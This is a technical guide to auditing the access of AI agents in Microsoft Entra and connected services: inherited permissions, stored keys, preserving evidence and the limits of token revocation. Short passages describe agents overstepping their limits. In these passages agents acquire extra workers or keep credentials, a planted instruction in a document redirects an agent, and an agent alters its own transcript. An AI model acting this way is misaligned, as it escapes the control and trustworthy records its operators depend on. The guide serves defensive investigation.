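Quarkslab's free program QAZPT follows many of these chains and calculates what each identity can reach. It omits Azure roles and temporary roles, and only partly covers groups.

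### Stored credentials

Adding a credential to an identity usually doesn't change what that identity may do, but it adds another way to sign in as that identity. An investigator needs to find every credential, because replacing one secret leaves the others working.

Quarkslab found that Entra keeps an application's credentials in three places. The portal shows the secrets and certificates on the application's registration. A service principal can also have its own secrets, which can be added only through Graph and don't appear in the portal. Federated credentials do appear in the portal, but Graph doesn't include them in the application's normal record, so finding them there takes a separate query.

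When an outside company built the application, the registration and its credentials are in that company's directory. Those credentials work in every organisation that has a service principal for the application. The customer can see what the application is permitted to do but not who holds its credentials.

### The agent's own settings

A company's directory has no record of a database key that an employee pasted into her agent, so the investigator also has to look at the agent itself. The main places to check are its connector accounts, the settings for its tool servers, environment variables (values a computer passes to a program when it starts), any password store it can open, and any browser profile it uses.

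Many programs that use MCP read their tool servers from a file like this invented one:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "customer-db": {
      "command": "customer-db-server",
      "env": { "DB_API_KEY": "(the key, in plain text)" }
    }
  }
}
```

The configuration file shows that the agent has a key, but not what the key allows. A server called "customer-db" might have a key for reading one table or for deleting the whole database. Only the service that issued the key can show the key's permissions, usually on a page where the service's administrators manage keys.

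A connector service's dashboard should list the accounts that a user has linked. She may have linked one through a personal login that her employer can't see, so it helps to ask her as well as check the company's connector account. The connector's tools may allow less than the token it holds. If the connector offers only read tools, the agent can only read through it, even if someone who stole the token could use it to write.

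### Resources that an agent acquires

An agent with permission to create things can end up with more authority than anyone gave it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies calls that return a new key, account, computer or agent. For instance, a company may allow its agent to start a cloud machine, and the same request could produce a machine with a narrow read-only role or one attached to a much broader service identity. Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor limited to records of the transaction cannot always distinguish the two, because the request, price and receipt can be identical.

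Spending limits don't fully control what an agent can access. In one example, an agent allowed to run one worker signs up for four free ones under different names. In another, an agent gets a refund for a service but keeps the credential that came with it.

Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource until a separate system has worked out what the resource can do. Their model accepted all 20 harmless sequences they had prepared and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but this tested only the design, not any real provider. They also audited five outside sources of information about resources, divided into 32 units. No single unit contained everything such a system would need to approve a resource.

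Most organisations have no such quarantine, so an investigator has to search audit logs for anything the agent's identities created. In Entra, a new agent identity's record has a `createdByAppId` field that identifies the application that created it. On GitHub, a fine-grained token can create SSH keys, which let a program sign in without a password. GitHub notes that these keys keep working after an organisation's owner revokes the token, so they need separate entries in the inventory.

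### How Entra Agent ID divides up an agent

Microsoft now has a separate set of directory records for AI agents, called Entra Agent ID. It uses four kinds of object:

- A blueprint is a template for agents. It holds the credentials that its agents use to sign in, and settings for which permissions they may inherit.
- A blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside one organisation. An administrator can grant it permissions that all its agents share.
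- An agent identity is the account of an individual agent, and can also have permissions and roles of its own.
- An agent user is an optional second account for services that accept only people. It can have a mailbox and join Teams channels.

```
blueprint (credentials, inheritance settings)
  └─ blueprint principal (shared permissions)
       ├─ agent identity 1 (its own permissions) ── agent user
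       └─ agent identity 2 (its own permissions)
```

An agent identity has no password or key. The blueprint signs in with its own credential and gets an intermediate token for one agent. The agent identity then exchanges that token for an access token to the target service. Compass Security, a Swiss security-testing firm, points out that anyone who obtains the blueprint's credential could therefore sign in as any of its agents.

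Inheritance has two conditions. An administrator must grant the permission to the blueprint principal, and the blueprint must allow agents to inherit permissions for that API. Microsoft describes how Entra merges inherited permissions with any that the agent identity has directly when it issues a token. If D is the set of direct permissions, G the set that the blueprint principal holds and I the set that the blueprint allows agents to inherit, the permissions that apply to the agent are:

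```
T = D ∪ (G ∩ I)
```

Suppose an agent identity has direct permission to read calendars. Its blueprint principal has permission to read mail and files through Graph, and the blueprint allows inheritance for Graph. The agent can then read calendars, mail and files, but its own record lists only the calendar permission. The investigator has to combine direct and inherited permissions separately for delegated and application permissions, because a blueprint can pass on one kind and not the other.

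Entra does not copy inherited permissions onto the agent identity's record. Microsoft's documentation, now slightly out of date, says these permissions appear only in the token, not in the admin centre or Graph. Semperis' *Understanding and Preventing Entra ID Agent Identity Attacks*, a guide from a company that sells identity-security products, found two new fields in Graph's beta version that list them. The standard version lacks those fields, so a tool that relies on it can report that an agent has no permissions when it has many.

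A token is a useful check where one is available, but it covers only one API and contains only the permissions that applied when Entra issued it. An agent's authority can also grow without any change to its own record. If the blueprint allows every permission for an API, all the blueprint's current and future agents inherit any permission for that API that an administrator later adds to the blueprint principal.

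The developer's list of required permissions can also be incomplete, because an administrator may approve extra permissions that the application requests later, and agents can inherit those too. Entra Diff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an automated summary of a change to Microsoft's documentation, reports that agent identities cannot ask for consent interactively and need delegated permissions from the blueprint in advance. If that is right, most of these agents' delegated permissions will be missing from their own records.

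Published sources disagree about whether agent identities can join groups. Semperis reports that only agent users can, while Compass Security lists group membership among the access that agent identities can receive. Microsoft also documents access packages, which are bundles of access that an agent can request for itself and may include group memberships. It is safest to check the group memberships of both agent users and agent identities.

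Agents built in Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry before Agent ID existed are ordinary service principals, according to Semperis, so a list filtered by blueprint will leave them out.

### What Entra lets an agent have

Microsoft blocks some powerful permissions for agent identities. Compass Security tested these blocks by trying to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 resources (the APIs and services that define the permissions), and published the results in June 2026. Entra blocked 97 of the permissions and allowed the other 944, or about 91%.

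That percentage counts a trivial permission and a very powerful one equally, so it doesn't measure danger. It also describes what an administrator could grant, not what organisations have granted. More worryingly, the 944 included six Graph application permissions that Compass classes as dangerous enough to threaten the whole directory. For example, Entra blocks `Application.ReadWrite.All` but allows `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which also lets an agent add credentials to other applications. An investigator therefore can't assume that Microsoft blocks the most dangerous permissions.

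The restrictions on roles had similar gaps. Entra blocked the assignment of Global Administrator to an agent identity but allowed Exchange Administrator, which covers the mail system. Compass encountered no restrictions on Azure roles, including Owner. According to Microsoft's documentation, agent users cannot hold privileged administrator roles, but Semperis assigned them three of the 32 roles that Entra marks as privileged.

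One of those three was AI Administrator. In another experiment, Compass ran about 460 tests of who could change the Agent ID objects, and 60 succeeded. AI Administrators, Agent ID Administrators and a blueprint's owners could perform every action Compass tried on the blueprint, including adding credentials. If an agent user is an AI Administrator, a cautious investigator would therefore count every agent in the organisation as within its reach.

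Compass also found that a blueprint principal can always create new agent identities, even when neither the portal nor Graph lists that permission, so a blueprint with no agents still belongs in the inventory. An outside company that owns a blueprint holds its credential and could create an agent that inherits whatever the customer approved.

Compass did this work in about two weeks on a product that was changing quickly, so some details may already be out of date. Its results also conflict with Microsoft's documentation in places. For example, Microsoft lists Cloud Application Administrator as a role that can manage agent identities, but holders of that role could not control any Agent ID objects in Compass's tests.

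### A worked example

Dana is an invented employee at a company with 600 SharePoint sites, where Microsoft 365 users keep shared files. She can open 40 of them. Her AI assistant is an ordinary service principal, and a search of all the records finds five access paths:

| Path | Where the record is | Limits | Authority along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Dana's consent to read files | `oAuth2PermissionGrant` in Entra | Only what Dana can open | Read 40 sites |
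| (b) An application permission to read files | `appRoleAssignment` in Entra | None | Read 600 sites |
| (c) A storage role held by the "Reporting tools" group | Group membership in Entra, role assignment in Azure | One storage account | Read, write and delete its files |
| (d) Dana's classic GitHub token | Her GitHub settings and the connector service | Repositories that Dana can change; the connector allows reading and writing | Read and change 12 repositories |
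| (e) A customer-database key | The assistant's settings file and the database's list of keys | Reading only | Read 80,000 customer records |

Combining the paths gives the total:

- The assistant can read 600 sites. Dana's 40 are among them, so the total is not 640.
- It can read, write and delete files in one storage account.
- It can read and change 12 repositories.
- It can read 80,000 customer records.

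To end the assistant's access to the sites, someone has to remove both (a) and (b).

Very few people would see the whole list. An administrator who opens the assistant's permissions in Entra would find (a) and (b). A search for directory roles would miss (c), as would QAZPT, because the role belongs to Azure. The owner of the company's GitHub organisation can't see Dana's classic token. The database administrator can see a key but may not know that the assistant uses it.

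The total is also a minimum. It leaves out any access the assistant could gain by reading a password saved in a document on one of the 600 sites. It also leaves out combinations of paths, such as copying customer records into a code repository.

### Authority granted and authority used

Logs are a second source of information about the assistant. Suppose the file logs show that over 30 days it opened six sites on Dana's behalf and 11 in its own name, with four sites in both groups. It used 6 + 11 − 4 = 13 different sites.

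| Resource | Granted | Used in 30 days | Weakness of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint | 600 sites | 13 sites | It covers only 30 days |
| Storage account | Read, write, delete | Unknown | Nobody had turned on logging of file access |
| GitHub | 12 repositories | At most 3 | The entries name Dana, who also works there herself |
| Customer database | 80,000 records | At most 3,000 | A reporting script uses the same key |

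The assistant did not use 587 of the SharePoint sites it can access, which is a good reason to replace its application permission with a narrower one. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* similarly recommends reviewing inherited permissions and removing the unused ones. The 587 sites still count towards the assistant's authority, because someone could hijack the assistant and use that access.

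An investigator who looked only at logs would therefore underestimate what the assistant can do. The logs could also miss actions it took in someone else's name, through services that don't keep suitable records, or before the period the logs cover.

Configuration records don't show which paths the agent has used, and an investigator won't find a path in them without thinking to look for it. Logs can help find paths the investigator missed. If the storage log had been on and had shown an upload by the assistant, an investigator who had found only (a) and (b) would have known that the list was incomplete.

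Entra's sign-in logs show that an agent obtained a token for a service, but the service's own logs usually record what the agent did next. The sign-in logs have filters for agents, but Entra's audit logs record the creation of an agent identity as "Create service principal" and the creation of an agent user as "Create user". Searching the event names for "agent" could therefore miss both.

### How many grants go unreviewed

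Dana's five paths would be less of a problem if people regularly checked what they had connected. The best direct measurement predates AI agents of this kind. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, surveyed 214 people and used a browser extension to collect the actual list of applications connected to each person's account.

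The researchers found at least one third-party application on 67% of the accounts. These applications had held access for a mean of 285 days and a median of 142. About four in five people who had them rarely or never reviewed them. The researchers showed each of these people up to three of their own applications, and a third could not remember authorising at least one.

Participants' memories were unreliable even about whether they had any grants. Of the 95 people in the second survey who had earlier answered "no" or "unsure" when asked if they had ever given an application access, 52 had a grant on their account. This is a good reason to read the records instead of relying on employees' memories. The participants were younger than the general population and used personal accounts, so the exact percentages may not apply to a workplace.

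There are fewer independent figures from 2025 and 2026, and they measure different things. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings Part 1* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the organisations the company reviews have applications from outside companies in their directories, often with extensive application permissions. Compass gives no count, and its clients chose to pay for a security review.

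Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, examined 62 applications, chosen for variety, from Google's marketplace for workplace add-ons. They inferred each application's needs from its description and judged that 50 of the 62 requested more data than they needed. By their assessment, only 19 needed data on a schedule. The other 43 needed it just once, at installation, or when the user did something, yet a normal OAuth grant would let them access the data at any time.

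Automatic expiry removes some forgotten grants. But Li and colleagues note that most providers end an application's access only after six months without use, so an assistant that checks for new mail every hour never loses its access this way.

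## Preserving logs and records before clean-up

Every way of taking access from an agent also removes some evidence of what it could do or what it did.

| Clean-up action | What it can destroy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an application in Entra | Policy settings on its service principal at once; nearly everything else after 30 days | Its properties and permissions, for 30 days |
| Removing a grant | The record of which permissions the application had | Audit log entries, until they expire |
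| Replacing a key | The old key's identifier, start date and expiry date | An audit log entry for the change |
| Ending an agent's session | The text the model was working from | Whatever the agent had already saved to disk |
| Wiping an agent's memory | Stored facts and notes, including any instructions an intruder planted | Logs at the services the agent used |

A grant and an agent's live working text are the hardest of these to recover. Copying a key's details takes about a minute.

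### Disabling before deleting

In its playbook for compromised applications, Microsoft cautions that a team might not want to delete the application or replace its credentials straight away. The usual first step is to disable sign-in, which stops the application from getting new tokens but leaves its records in place. Microsoft's reason is that this gives the response team and the affected business unit time to work out what a deletion or a new key would break. Disabling sign-in also preserves evidence, though Microsoft doesn't mention that at this step.

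In Entra, an administrator can disable sign-in for an application or deactivate it. Both options are reversible and keep the configuration, according to Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*. Disabling sign-in acts on the service principal and affects one organisation, while deactivation acts on the application's registration and affects every organisation that uses the application. A company that uses another company's agent has only the service principal in its own directory, so it can disable sign-in but can't deactivate the agent.

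Deactivating an application doesn't cancel access tokens that Entra has already issued. These usually expire within an hour, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026). An owner can also reactivate the application, so Microsoft recommends removing the other owners first. The list of owners shows who could have added a credential, so an investigator should save the list before anyone changes it.

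For Dana's assistant, disabling the service principal would block new tokens for three of the five access paths: her consent, the application permission and the storage role. The GitHub token and the database key would keep working, because Entra didn't issue them.

If hundreds of employees use the same application, disabling it could stop their work too. Microsoft tells organisations to weigh that disruption, and to consider moving on to recovery if it is too great. In recovery, the team adds a new credential and immediately removes the old ones. The team should save its records before changing the credentials.

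Administrators can also disable a single Entra agent identity or a whole blueprint. For a wider emergency, Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes blocking every agent in the organisation through Conditional Access, Entra's rules about who may sign in and under what conditions. Microsoft recommends running these rules in report-only mode first to see what they would block. That is sensible for a planned change, but the agents can keep working while the rules are in that mode.

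### What a recoverable deletion keeps

When someone deletes an application or service principal, Entra normally keeps it in a recycle bin for 30 days (soft deletion). Restoring an application's registration also restores the records of permission consents and assigned users and groups in its home organisation. An investigator can read a deleted service principal through Graph without restoring it, although the admin centre doesn't show it. An organisation can't extend the 30 days, and an administrator can empty the bin early. After permanent deletion, nobody can restore the application, including Microsoft's support staff.

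The recycle bin has several gaps:

- **Policies.** Restoring an application doesn't restore its Conditional Access policies, as Microsoft warns. An agent could therefore come back with its old permissions but without a rule that used to restrict its sign-ins.
- **Grants.** Microsoft lists the types of object that Entra soft-deletes, and grants are not among them. If someone removes a grant but leaves the application in place, the grant's record is gone for good.
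- **Managed identities.** An investigator can view a deleted managed identity for 30 days but can't restore it, according to Microsoft's *Deletion and recovery of applications FAQ*.

After someone deletes an agent blueprint, Entra also soft-deletes all the blueprint's agent identities and their user accounts, but Microsoft warns that this can happen hours or days later. If an administrator restores the blueprint principal before then, the agents are unaffected. After that, someone has to restore each agent separately. In the audit log, these deletions appear under an application called "Delete Agent Identities Task" with no application ID, which an investigator could easily mistake for an intruder.

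Entra's backup service is a poor substitute for saving records by hand. It makes one backup a day and keeps each for up to five days, according to *Recover application secrets using Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery (Preview)* (2026). If an intruder changed a setting a week ago, every remaining backup contains the change. The service can restore delegated permissions that an administrator granted for all users, but not those that individual users granted, as Dana did.

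### What to save, and in what order

The usual rule is to collect whatever will disappear soonest first and leave analysis until later. For ordinary computers, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) puts memory before temporary files, and temporary files before the disk. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a similar order for AI systems. It starts with the running state and the context window, which is the text the model currently has as input. Logs, document stores and the model's own files come later.

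Directory records are different because they mostly disappear when somebody cleans up. The person at the admin console can therefore work through them before changing anything:

1. **The configuration.** Save the records that show the agent's authority, including its owners, grants, roles and groups. Export the full records, because a screenshot may leave out fields.
2. **Credential identifiers and dates.** Save these for both the application's registration and its service principal.
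3. **Consent events.** Entra's audit log calls these "Consent to application". They can show who agreed, when, from which network address, and whether the consent covered the whole organisation. For a delegated grant, this may be the only record of when access began.
4. **Sign-in and activity logs.** Save Entra's logs and those of each service the agent could reach.
5. **The agent's own records.** Save its prompts, tool calls, memory and scheduled jobs, and the connector service's records.

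An invented credential record might look like this:

```
{
  "displayName": "assistant-production",
  "keyId": "5d0c3b7e-0000-4000-8000-1f2e3d4c5b6a",
  "startDateTime": "2026-03-02T10:15:00Z",
  "endDateTime": "2027-03-02T10:15:00Z",
  "secretText": null
}
```

The last field is empty because Entra doesn't return existing secrets, so this record is safe to save. The team can later use the `keyId` to check that it removed the right key.

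If the agent is still running, its live state could vanish while someone works through the first four items, so a second person should copy it at the same time. Brezinski and Killalea suggest splitting the work across a team like this, while going step by step on each machine. Someone working alone should usually start with the live state, because the directory records will remain unless someone deletes them.

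### How long the logs last

Some logs may expire before an investigation starts. By default, Microsoft keeps Entra logs for at most a month. It keeps the separate Microsoft 365 audit log, which is part of Purview, for longer. Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email-security product, has different retention limits, which matter if the agent could use a mailbox.

| Record | How long Microsoft keeps it |
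|---|---|
| Entra audit and sign-in logs, free licence | 7 days |
| Entra audit and sign-in logs, P1 or P2 licence | 30 days |
| Graph activity logs (P1 or P2 only) | Not kept unless the customer exports them |
| Microsoft 365 audit log, Standard | 180 days |
| Microsoft 365 audit log, Premium | One year, extendable to 10 years |
| Defender for Office 365 Plan 1, details of emails | 30 days |

These periods are short compared with the age of many grants. If workplace grants are even roughly as old as the personal ones Balash and colleagues found, a 30-day log will often no longer contain the consent event by the time anyone looks for it.

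Upgrading a licence after an incident doesn't bring back expired log entries. Graph activity logs begin only when an administrator turns them on, so they don't cover what an agent did before then. Turning them on before disabling the agent is still worthwhile, because they could show what it does with any unexpired tokens.

The clean-up itself may depend on these logs. If a compromised application could read a store of other secrets, Microsoft recommends that the team first replace the ones the application fetched. Without a log of those requests, the team has to treat every secret in the store as equally urgent.

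A customer can't list the credentials of an agent that another company built, but Entra's sign-in logs can show whether the agent's blueprint signed in with a secret, as Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains. A secret that an intruder has added but not yet used won't appear in those logs.

An exported log can be missing entries even when it looks complete. Microsoft explains that a download from Entra's admin centre contains only the entries that match the filters on the screen. A search can also appear to return nothing when Entra is limiting requests because of heavy demand, according to *Access activity logs in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). An investigator who gets an empty result should check for error 429 ("too many requests") and try again before concluding that nothing happened. It also helps to save the search terms, filters and time range with each export.

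### The agent's own records

A service's log might show that an agent sent an email, but not that a planted instruction in a document led it to do so. The agent's own records may show that connection.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) is the most detailed study of where an agent keeps such records. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, used it one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each action. They then compared each copy with the one before to see which files the action had changed.

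Most of OpenClaw's records were in one hidden folder. The session transcripts were the most detailed, containing the conversation, the model's reasoning traces and each tool call. The folder also held memory files, a searchable database of memories, scheduled jobs with logs of past runs, and older copies of the settings. Runtime logs were in a separate temporary folder, so someone who copied only the hidden folder would miss them.

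The study covers one version of one product, and other agents will store their records elsewhere. But many agents, like the one studied, can act differently when given the same input twice, so an investigator who has lost the transcript can't reliably recreate it by giving the agent the same task again.

The context window is easier to lose than the transcript because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, systems rarely save it, and it may disappear when the session ends. They also recommend taking a snapshot of any document store the agent searches, because its contents can change. If somebody deletes a poisoned document during clean-up, a later search won't show what the agent read.

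A company that uses a hosted agent can't copy the agent's folder, so it has to ask the provider for the records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard way for providers to disclose such evidence. AI Investigations (2026), an unofficial playbook, suggests writing to the model provider on the first day, because its logs may last 30 days or less. The request should name the account and the time window, and ask the provider to keep the logs until the investigation ends. The same request makes sense for a connector service, which may have the only record of which stored account the agent used for each call.

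An organisation can only preserve records of activity that it logged at the time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends that organisations routinely keep at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls and document searches of their AI systems.

The user's memory is also evidence, so Dana should promptly write down what she asked the assistant to do. Investigators will need to separate her instructions from the agent's own choices.

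### Keeping the evidence trustworthy

Most incidents never reach a court. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency also known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, accepts that a team may not need formal custody procedures every time. It still treats whatever the team collects as evidence, and asks the team to preserve its integrity and a record of where it came from. A short note for each file covers most of this:

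```
file:       assistant-grants.json
source:     Microsoft Graph, delegated permission grants
collected:  2026-12-04T09:42:10Z, by R. Osei
sha256:     (the file's hash)
stored:     2026-12-04T09:50:00Z, restricted evidence store
```

The "Z" means the times are in UTC. Logs from Entra, GitHub and a laptop may use different time zones, and a laptop's clock may be wrong. Brezinski and Killalea recommend recording which time zone each timestamp uses and how far each clock has drifted. Without these details, an investigator could put a consent and the first use of a token in the wrong order.

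A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. If the file changes, so does its hash, so anyone can later check whether the file has been altered. Brezinski and Killalea's sample tools include one for SHA-1, but researchers have since broken SHA-1, and SHA-256 is a safer choice. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was first hashed. An agent that can write to its own folder could have altered a transcript before then, so investigators should compare transcripts with logs that the agent couldn't edit.

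The evidence also needs to be stored where the agent can't reach it. Dana's assistant can read all 600 of her company's SharePoint sites, so a SharePoint folder would be a bad choice. Few people should have access to the evidence, partly because prompts and mail logs can contain private information about employees who did nothing wrong.

Copying an agent's folder as evidence can also copy its live credentials. Gruber and Hilgert found a file of OAuth tokens and API keys alongside OpenClaw's other records. Anyone who can open such a copy can use those credentials until someone revokes them.

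For everyday work, investigators can replace each secret with its identifier, or with a hash if it has no identifier. A hash of a long random token lets them recognise the same token elsewhere, but nobody can use the hash to sign in. Hashing doesn't protect a short password, because someone could guess the password and check it against the hash. Removing secrets changes the file, so the team should keep the original encrypted under tighter restrictions and give the edited copy its own hash.

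### When evidence has to wait

The main objection to saving evidence first is that it gives an intruder more time. NIST warns that delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems. Agents make the problem worse because they work quickly. Suppose someone hijacks Dana's assistant, which can read 80,000 customer records. If it reads 100 records per request and makes ten requests a second, it can copy them all in 80 seconds, which is faster than even a well-organised team can save its evidence.

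Responders can usually cut off access without losing evidence. Disabling an application blocks new tokens but keeps its records, so collection can continue afterwards. Even in a guide about preserving evidence, Brezinski and Killalea list closing off outside access before collection. In its guidance on stolen tokens, Microsoft accepts that details about an attacker sometimes matter more than an immediate response, but it also recommends containment first.

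Disabling access may not stop an agent immediately, because existing tokens may last up to an hour or so, and many fixed keys can't be turned off without deleting them. Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a machine from the network can trigger a program that wipes evidence. If an intruder may control the machine the agent runs on, that is a reason to copy the machine's memory before disconnecting it, unless the agent is doing serious harm in the meantime.

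Collecting records in parallel shortens the delay. One person can disable the application while another exports its grants and a third copies the agent's live state. Scripts written and tested beforehand help even more, because they can save the main directory records while the team is still deciding what to do.

The team can close each route as it finds it, or wait and close them all together. Microsoft recommends closing them together when an intruder may also have an administrator's credentials. If the team closes only one route, the intruder could notice and use another to create more. But to close them together, the team must first list them, and the intruder can use every route in the meantime. Waiting makes sense only if the list is nearly complete and nobody is doing serious damage.

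Immediate revocation should win in these cases:

- The agent is currently copying sensitive data, deleting files or spending money.
- Someone has published a working key, so anyone could use it.
- The agent can add credentials or create new identities, and the team can block this at once.
- The team already has copies of the records that revocation would destroy.

If there is time, someone should record the credential's identifier and dates before replacing it, and note the exact time of revocation. Replacing a key destroys little other evidence, so preserving evidence is seldom a good reason to leave a stolen key working. Removing a user's grant destroys more, but exporting that one record first should take only moments. Once the application is disabled, it can't get new tokens, so deleting it can nearly always wait until the team has finished collecting evidence.

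## What standards and product documents say revocation does

An agent can keep working for an hour or more after someone successfully revokes its token, removes its grant or disables its application. The delay depends mainly on how a service checks the tokens it receives.

A service has to ask the authorization server whether an opaque token (one that is only a reference) is valid, so it can learn that the token has been revoked. If it checks a self-contained token by its signature alone, which it can do without asking the server, it won't learn of a revocation.

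Suppose the employee's assistant gets a self-contained, one-hour token at 10:00, and she revokes the assistant's access at 10:05. The authorization server stops issuing new tokens, but the file service keeps accepting the old one until 11:00. At ten requests a second, the assistant could make 33,000 more requests in those 55 minutes.

Entra's access tokens are self-contained. Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes but found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk.

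### The OAuth revocation request

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out a standard way for an application to give up a token. The application sends the token to the authorization server, together with its own credentials:

```
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Authorization: Basic (the assistant's ID and secret)

token=(the refresh token)&token_type_hint=refresh_token
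```

The server checks the application's credentials, confirms that it issued the token to that application, and then cancels the token. The employee and her company don't have the assistant's secret, so they normally can't send this request themselves and have to use whatever page or command the provider offers.

The effect on related tokens depends on which token the application asks the server to revoke. Servers must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. If an application revokes a refresh token, a server that supports both should also cancel every access token from the same grant. If the application revokes an access token, the server may leave the refresh token working, and the assistant could use it to get a new access token. A clean-up script should therefore revoke the refresh token.

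A success reply is weak evidence that anything changed, because the server returns code 200 both when it has revoked a token and when the token it received was already invalid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that an invalid token is already unusable, so the application has nothing to fix. But if a script cuts off the last few characters of a token by mistake, it can get the same 200 while the real token keeps working. Code 503 is clearer because it means the application must assume the token still exists.

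The standard also allows for a short period in which a revocation has reached some of a provider's servers but not others. The standard was designed for cleaning up after a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say it is not generally meant to counter token theft.

Entra doesn't support this request, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, a blog post that accompanies a study by the security company ERNW. Even if it did, the request would reach only the authorization server, so a service that checks self-contained tokens itself would still accept a revoked one.

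### Asking whether a token is active

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a way for a service to check a token with the authorization server. The service sends the token and receives a reply that includes an `active` field, set to true or false. Introspection works for both self-contained and opaque tokens, provided the service makes the request.

Asking about every request creates a lot of traffic, so services may save the answers for a while. If the file service saves each answer for ten minutes, it can accept a token for up to ten minutes after revocation. Richer forbids services from using a saved answer after the token's stated expiry time, and notes that highly sensitive systems can turn off saving.

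When a service checks with the authorization server whether a token is active, a result of "false" can mean that the token was revoked, has expired or never existed. The server also returns "false" if the service isn't allowed to query that token, which could still work at another service. Because the server is not supposed to give the reason, an investigator should run the check from the service that the agent uses.

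Microsoft Entra doesn't support token introspection, which lets a service ask the authorization server whether a token is still valid. According to Insinuator, Microsoft's reason is that an extra query for every request would take too many resources at its scale. A separate proposal would have let services download a list of revoked tokens, but it expired before becoming a standard.

### Tokens obtained from other tokens

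Token exchange makes clean-up harder because it normally leaves the old token valid, so there are two tokens to revoke. The new token can also keep working after the old one stops.

The new token usually comes without a refresh token, but Jones and colleagues allow one when an application needs access after the original credential has stopped working, for example because the user is away. An agent that works overnight fits that description. If the employee's assistant obtains such a refresh token for a specialist agent, the specialist could keep renewing its access until someone revokes that token as well.

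### Sending news of a change

Under the Shared Signals Framework, systems notify each other when something changes, which avoids constant queries. A transmitter sends these notices, called events, to a receiver. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events most relevant to access. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that the OpenID Foundation has approved both documents as final specifications.

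An event about the employee might look like this, in shortened form:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "sub_id": { "format": "email", "email": "employee@example.com" },
  "events": {
    "(…)/session-revoked": { "event_timestamp": 1796464800 }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the transmitter and the receiver. The rest means that the employee's sessions ended at the given time. The receiver has to work out which sessions and tokens this affects, including any her assistant uses, and end them.

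Other events cover changes to credentials, the claims inside a token, a device's compliance with company rules, and the estimated risk of a user or device. The standard's list of credential types includes passwords, certificates and security keys, but not API keys or application secrets. The operators of two systems can agree to send events about these two missing types, but neither can assume that the other's system supports them.

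Two products can conform to the same profile and still not work together on revocation. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft from July, lists three uses: ending sessions, reporting credential changes and reporting device compliance. A product has to support only one of them. A transmitter that reports only device compliance would therefore conform, but it could not notify a receiver that an administrator had ended a session. The draft also sets no deadline for a receiver to act on an event.

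### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's version of this approach is continuous access evaluation (CAE). Entra notifies certain services when any of five things happens to a user:

- An administrator disables or deletes her account.
- Someone changes or resets her password.
- Someone turns on multifactor authentication for her.
- An administrator revokes all her refresh tokens.
- Entra's risk detection rates her as high risk.

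Microsoft built CAE first for Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams, although SharePoint doesn't support the risk event. When an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens, the process works like this:

1. Entra sends the event to the services that subscribe to it.
2. The agent presents an access token that hasn't expired yet.
3. The service finds the event, rejects the token and returns a "claim challenge", which means that the agent needs a new token from Entra.
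4. The agent takes the challenge and its refresh token to Entra, which asks the user to sign in again.

With nobody there to sign in, an unattended agent loses its access through that token. Microsoft aims for this to happen in near real time but allows up to 15 minutes for events to reach the services.

Microsoft tells developers that both the application and the service have to support CAE. An agent without that support gets ordinary tokens, which usually last about an hour. CAE also doesn't cover guest accounts, which companies often give to contractors and partners. The list of services that support CAE is growing. Wong (2025), in *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps*, announced support in Microsoft's tools for managing code, with the rollout due to finish that December.

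CAE tokens can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that this doesn't weaken security, because events now end access when necessary. That is reasonable for the events on Microsoft's list, but Insinuator points out that the list doesn't include removing a role or group assignment. Insinuator leaves open whether services notice such a change before a token expires. If they don't, a 28-hour token would make the delay much longer than an ordinary one would. The OpenID standard does have an event for changed token claims, and uses a change of role as its example.

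Microsoft warns that changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange and SharePoint. An administrator can apply the change sooner by revoking the affected user's sessions. That command acts only on users, so it doesn't help when the agent itself is a member of the group that gives it a role.

### CAE for service principals

Those five events happen to user accounts, and an agent that signs in as itself doesn't have one. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a separate version for service principals, which covers three events: an administrator disables the service principal, an administrator deletes it, or Entra rates it as high risk.

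This narrower version applies only to requests that an organisation's own line-of-business applications make to Microsoft Graph, so an agent from an outside company would not qualify, even if it could read every file in the organisation. It also excludes managed identities, and developers have to turn it on in each application.

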